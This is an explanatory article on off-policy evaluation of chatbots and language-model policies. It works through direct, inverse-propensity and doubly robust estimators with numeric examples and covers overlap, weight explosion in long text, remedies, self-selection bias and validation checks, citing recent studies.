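A user who follows one of two responses doesn't learn how the other would have worked. But a company that runs a chatbot can record what happened to thousands of users who saw different responses, and use the record to estimate how well a new version would do before releasing it. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. (The term "off-policy" also has a second meaning. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, use it for training data whose responses came from a different model.)

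The company's log has selective labels, as bail records do, because it contains outcomes only for the responses that the old policy showed. But unlike a judge, a chatbot usually picks its responses at random, and the company can record the probabilities and use them to correct the estimate.

### What to record

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The whole prompt, including earlier messages and hidden instructions | The new policy has to face the same situation |
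| The response | The outcome belongs to this response only |
| The probability that the old policy would show this response | Weighting requires it |
| The outcome, under a definition chosen in advance | Otherwise the company can pick a definition that favours the new version |

Companies can easily forget to save the probability. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a 23-session pilot in which researchers had to reconstruct it by predicting the chatbot's choices of tool and style. Their predicted probabilities for tools were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the old policy showed a response 20% of the time and the new one would show it 80% of the time, the response should count four times. A company that made a 16-point error and put the old figure at 36% would count it only 2.2 times.

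### Three estimators

Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a common question, A and B, and the company has logged 100 outcomes.

| | Times shown | Good outcomes | Old probability | New probability | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48 (60%) | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| B | 20 | 16 (80%) | 20% | 80% | 4 |

The old policy succeeded 64 times out of 100. The company wants to know how often the new policy would succeed.

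The direct method predicts the outcome of each response and averages the predictions, weighted by how often the new policy would show each response. Here the predictions are the success rates in the log, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76. With thousands of different prompts, the company would train a model to predict outcomes. The estimate is wrong if the model is wrong about the responses the new policy would show most often, which may be the ones that appear least often in the log.

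Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses no predictions. It multiplies each logged outcome by a weight, the new probability divided by the old one:

estimate = average of (new probability / old probability) × outcome

A good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, so the estimate is (48 × 0.25 + 16 × 4)/100 = 0.76. The weighting works because the old policy shows each response with its old probability, and multiplying that probability by the weight gives the new one.

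IPS is more sensitive to chance than the direct estimate. Suppose the old policy happened to show B 25 times instead of 20, with the same success rates. The direct estimate would still be 0.76, but IPS would give (45 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/100 = 0.91. Analysts often correct for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100, which gives 0.77 here.

Dudík, Langford and Li combined the two methods for problems of this kind in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the weights to correct its errors:

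estimate = direct estimate + average of weight × (outcome − prediction)

Suppose the company's model wrongly predicts 60% for both answers. The direct estimate is then 0.60. The predictions for A are right on average, so A's errors cancel. B had 16 good outcomes, 4 more than the model predicted, and each counts four times, so the correction is 4 × 4/100 = 0.16. Adding this to the direct estimate gives 0.76 again.

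| | Direct | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and probabilities both right | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Model predicts 60% for both answers | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company thinks the old policy showed each answer half the time | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Both mistakes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The doubly robust estimator needs only the predictions or the probabilities to be right, but it has no special protection if both are wrong.

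The correct estimate of 0.76 is still uncertain. The estimated improvement of 12 percentage points has a standard error of about 6 points, because it depends heavily on only 20 outcomes for B. From this log, we can't quite rule out that the new policy is no better than the old one.

### When the old policy never showed a response

If the old policy had shown A all 100 times, with 60 good outcomes, the log would contain no information about B. The new policy's success rate could be anything from 12%, if B never works, to 92%, if B always works.

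All three methods would still produce a number. IPS would give A a weight of 0.2 and return 0.12, as if B always failed. Dividing by the sum of the weights would return 0.60, as if B worked as often as A. The direct method would return an estimate based on the model's prediction for B, and the doubly robust correction couldn't fix that prediction because there are no outcomes for B.

Off-policy evaluation by weighting requires overlap, meaning that for each kind of prompt, the old policy sometimes gave each response the new policy would give. If a chatbot gives blunt advice about spreadsheets but never about careers, its logs provide no evidence on how blunt career advice would work.

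### Estimating what raters would prefer

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formulation of the problem for language models. In its setting, the old model ranks several responses to each prompt, and a person then ranks the same responses. The model agrees with the person if both put the same response first. The goal is to estimate how often a different model would agree, without collecting more human rankings.

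They adapted the three estimators and improved the weighting by using the fact that raters see the whole list. Suppose every list contains both A and B, and the old policy puts A first 80% of the time and the new one would do so 20% of the time. Ordinary IPS gives lists with A first a weight of 0.25 and lists with B first a weight of 4. But once a rater has said which response is better, the analyst knows how either order would have scored and doesn't need weights. If raters prefer B 75% of the time, the new policy would agree with them 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time.

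When a list contains only some of the possible responses, SetIPS compares how likely each policy was to produce that set of responses in any order. This keeps the weights smaller, but assumes that raters aren't influenced by the order in which they see the responses.

In simulations with seven possible responses, a doubly robust version of SetIPS did best when the prediction model had the right form. Adding enough noise to the prediction model's inputs made the direct method worse than weighting. Another test used 500 real prompts with seven responses each, with the model Phi-3 as the old policy and a new policy that moved gradually towards another model, Llama 3. SetIPS had the smallest error for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary IPS had the largest error throughout. The direct method did well on pairs, but mainly because the two best responses were about equally popular for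 most prompts, so a constant guess of 50% was nearly right.

The real-data test was easier in one respect than evaluating a chatbot, because both policies chose from the same seven responses, written by other models, and so overlapped by design.

### Agreement and consequences

Even when these estimates are accurate, they only measure what raters like. A company needs a different kind of log to estimate what happens to people who use the responses.

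| | Preference log | Outcome log |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Which response a rater preferred | What happened after someone used a response |
| Covers | Every response the rater compared | Usually only the response the user saw |
| Available | Immediately | After hours, months or years |
| Can estimate | How often raters would favour a new policy | How often a new policy would work |

Suppose that on first reading, users approve of answer A 90% of the time and answer B 50% of the time. Moving from the old policy to the new one would lower approval from 82% to 58% but raise the success rate from 64% to 76%. Both estimates can be correct. A company with only the preference log would keep the worse policy, and collecting more preferences would make it more confident in that choice.

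Features that make work look good may also be poor predictors of whether it succeeds. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studied software patches written by AI systems, using tests that could show whether each patch fixed the bug. Simple statistics about a patch explained about 35% of the variation in a score based on the patch's size, how local its changes were and how closely it kept to the issue. The same statistics explained only 8% of the variation in a score that depended mainly on whether the patch worked.

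An outcome log may be incomplete. Users rated 80% of the turns in the health coaching pilot, and users who don't report a result may differ from those who do, like patients who stop coming to a clinic.

### Why long text breaks the weights

A chatbot that writes freely chooses among far more than two responses. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is also a product. If the new model is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write each token, a response of 100 tokens has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 13,800. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003.

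Weights average 1 over the long run, so at most one response in 13,800 can have a weight of 13,800 or more. A log of 1,000 responses has at least a 93% chance of containing no such response. Estimates from most logs will therefore be too low, and estimates from the few logs that contain one will be far too high.

Analysts measure the damage with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

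In the example with two answers, the effective sample size is 100²/325, or about 31, so the 100 weighted outcomes are roughly as informative as 31 ordinary ones. Now suppose that each token the old model writes is equally likely to have a ratio of 1.1 or 0.9. The effective sample size of a log of 10,000 responses then falls quickly as the responses get longer.

| Tokens per response | Approximate effective sample size |
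|---|---|
| 20 | 8,200 |
| 100 | 3,700 |
| 200 | 1,400 |

The two models barely differ on any single token, but their differences accumulate.

The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) explain in *OTROPE* that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction is too, which leaves the analyst with the original predictions and their errors.

### Three remedies and their biases

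The simplest remedy is clipping, which caps the weights. According to *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020), weighting without clipping (a threshold of zero) is unbiased, but a logged probability near zero then produces an almost infinite weight. In the example, capping weights at 2 would halve B's weight and reduce the IPS estimate from 0.76 to 0.44. Clipping can only lower this estimate, because no outcome is negative. A doubly robust estimate with clipped weights only partly corrects a wrong prediction. If the model predicts 60% for both answers, the estimate is 0.68.

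Another option is to group similar responses and weight the groups instead of the exact wordings. The old and new models may almost never write the same sentences, but both may often tell users to restart the router. If the old model does so 50% of the time and the new one 60% of the time, the weight for that advice is only 1.2. Grouping biases the estimate when responses in the same group differ in how well they work. Suppose the advice works 80% of the time in the old model's wording but 50% of the time in the new model's, which leaves out a step. The estimate will then put the new model's success rate for this advice at 80%.

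*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for bandit data, which are records that contain an outcome only for the chosen action. The method gives an outcome the most weight for the sentence that produced it and less weight for sentences further away in meaning. The paper analyses the trade-off in how wide to make this neighbourhood of similar sentences. A wider neighbourhood makes the weights more stable but mixes in more responses that may work differently.

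They also used the third remedy, which is to evaluate the choice of prompt instead of the whole text. Their system adds an instruction to each request, and an unchanged language model writes the sentence. If a company uses five instructions and gives each at least a 10% chance for every request, no weight can exceed 10, however long the text is. The company can then evaluate new ways of choosing among those five instructions, but an estimate for a sixth instruction, or for a new model that responds differently to them, could be badly biased.

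With many instructions, the weights get large again. Kiyohara and colleagues tested a system that wrote film descriptions using one of 1,000 words related to films, genres and culture. They used 50,000 simulated records to learn a rule for choosing the word. On average, their method improved the descriptions about five times as much as the alternatives did. The outcomes came from a model trained on real film ratings, not from users responding to the descriptions. The test also measured how well the methods learn a better policy, not how accurately they estimate the success of a given one.

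Xiang and colleagues used similarity to evaluate a new model with labelled responses from an old one. Their method uses the labelled responses to correct the scores of AI judges, giving more weight to those that resemble the new model's responses. It assumes that the judges make similar errors on similar responses, and that the old model's responses cover the same range of meanings as the new model's. The table shows errors in estimating how often people would prefer a mixture of human and AI responses to other models' responses.

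| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 26 |
| IPS | 26 |
| Doubly robust | 13 |
| Judges plus their average error on the old model's responses | 11 |
| Judges plus corrections weighted by similarity | 7 |

The models' probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used a classifier to estimate the weights for IPS and the doubly robust method. Both methods might have done better with logged probabilities. The new method's error also varied considerably between repetitions. All of these figures concern preferences, not outcomes.

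### When users choose the model

Many services let users pick a model, and this can bias an outcome log even if every model has plenty of users. Suppose experienced programmers succeed 90% of the time and beginners 50% of the time, whichever model they use.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 25 | 75 |
| Beginners | 75 | 25 |
| Successes out of 100 | 60 | 80 |

The success rates are the same as in the earlier example, but here the models are equally good. An analyst who doesn't know which users are experienced would estimate a 76% success rate for showing B 80% of the time. The true rate is 70% under any policy. Weighting can't correct this error because the log doesn't record why users made their choices.

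Jin and Syrgkanis propose a small experiment that assigns models at random. The company saves the prompts and reruns each model on them to see what it would have written. They prove that the experiment and the reruns provide enough data to estimate each model's value. The log of users' own choices can make the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid without it. Their proof assumes that the model's output depends only on the saved input, so it covers single replies but not long conversations in which users steer the model.

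One study tested several ways of predicting scores for news summaries, then checked whether the doubly robust correction helped. Values were on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Data used for predictions | Error, direct | Error, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own choices only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Users' own choices pooled with the experiment | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Experiment, with text features learned from users' ratings | 0.020 | 0.056 |
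| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The correction helped only the predictions that used no experimental data. The experiments had 100 to 800 outcomes split among all the models, so the noise the correction added often outweighed the bias it removed. An AI judge scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated both the users' choices and the experiment, so a different method might work best in a real service.

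### Which estimator to use

If a chatbot chooses among a few fixed responses or instructions, and the company logged the probability of each choice, the doubly robust estimator is a sensible default. It works about as well as the direct method when the predictions are good, and it can correct poor ones.

For free text, the company can usually run the new model on logged prompts and collect fresh responses cheaply, but judging their quality is expensive. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, recommend training a predictor on a small set of trusted labels and applying it to the new responses, which is a form of the direct method. They compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. On average, the direct method ordered 94% of policy pairs correctly, and the doubly robust method did no better. IPS ordered 47% correctly, close to the 50% expected by chance.

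Their trusted labels came from another AI model, GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can imitate an expensive one. A company that wants to predict consequences has to replace those labels with real outcomes, including some for the new model's responses. The new model's outcomes are needed because a predictor that learned from one model's responses can be wrong about another's. For this reason, the predictor overestimated the trusted scores by an average of 0.31 for one of the five policies, which the researchers had designed to be unhelpful.

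Agents that take many steps, such as browsing websites, are harder to evaluate because each action changes what they see next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a model of the environment from old runs and simulating the new agent in it. This avoids reweighting the old runs, but the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts situations the old agent rarely reached.

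### Checks before trusting an estimate

A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one does not show that the estimate is reliable. When the old policy always showed A, every weight was 0.2, so the effective sample size was at its maximum of 100 even though the log contained nothing about B. The average weight revealed the problem, because it was 0.2 instead of 1. Landesberg and Narayan found the same problem with real text. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but IPS still ranked policies no better than chance.

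Analysts can also check the probabilities by evaluating a copy of the old model. Each response should then have a weight of 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan got only 26% before stabilising the weights, because they calculated the probabilities afterwards by feeding stored responses back into the models. Saving the probabilities when the model writes the response should avoid much of this error.

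One paper checks overlap in free text by limiting how improbable a response can be under the new model, with the limit set so that 90% of the new model's own responses fall within it. It then measures the share of logged responses within the same limit, and advises against relying on weights if that share is below 70%. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, the share was 19 to 49%.

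A small randomised holdout can create overlap where there is none. Suppose a company always shows A except in a random 5% of conversations, where it tosses a coin between A and B. Each user then has a 2.5% chance of seeing B, so 10,000 conversations will give about 250 outcomes for B and an effective sample size of about 390 for the new policy. If B could harm people, the company should test it some other way first.

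The final check is a live test that gives the new policy to a random group of users. Detecting a rise from 64% to 76% would take roughly 230 users in each group. If the new policy succeeds only 65% of the time in the test, the company should compare the gap between 65% and the estimated 76% with the uncertainty in both figures. The estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the two figures would be compatible. With a log 100 times as large, the same gap would mean that something was wrong with the log, the probabilities or the assumption that users had stayed the same.

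Jin and Syrgkanis also recommend confirming decisions with a live randomised test, although they did not run one. A company with old logs can get some of this evidence before it releases anything new by estimating the success rate of a version it has already launched and comparing the estimate with the actual rate.
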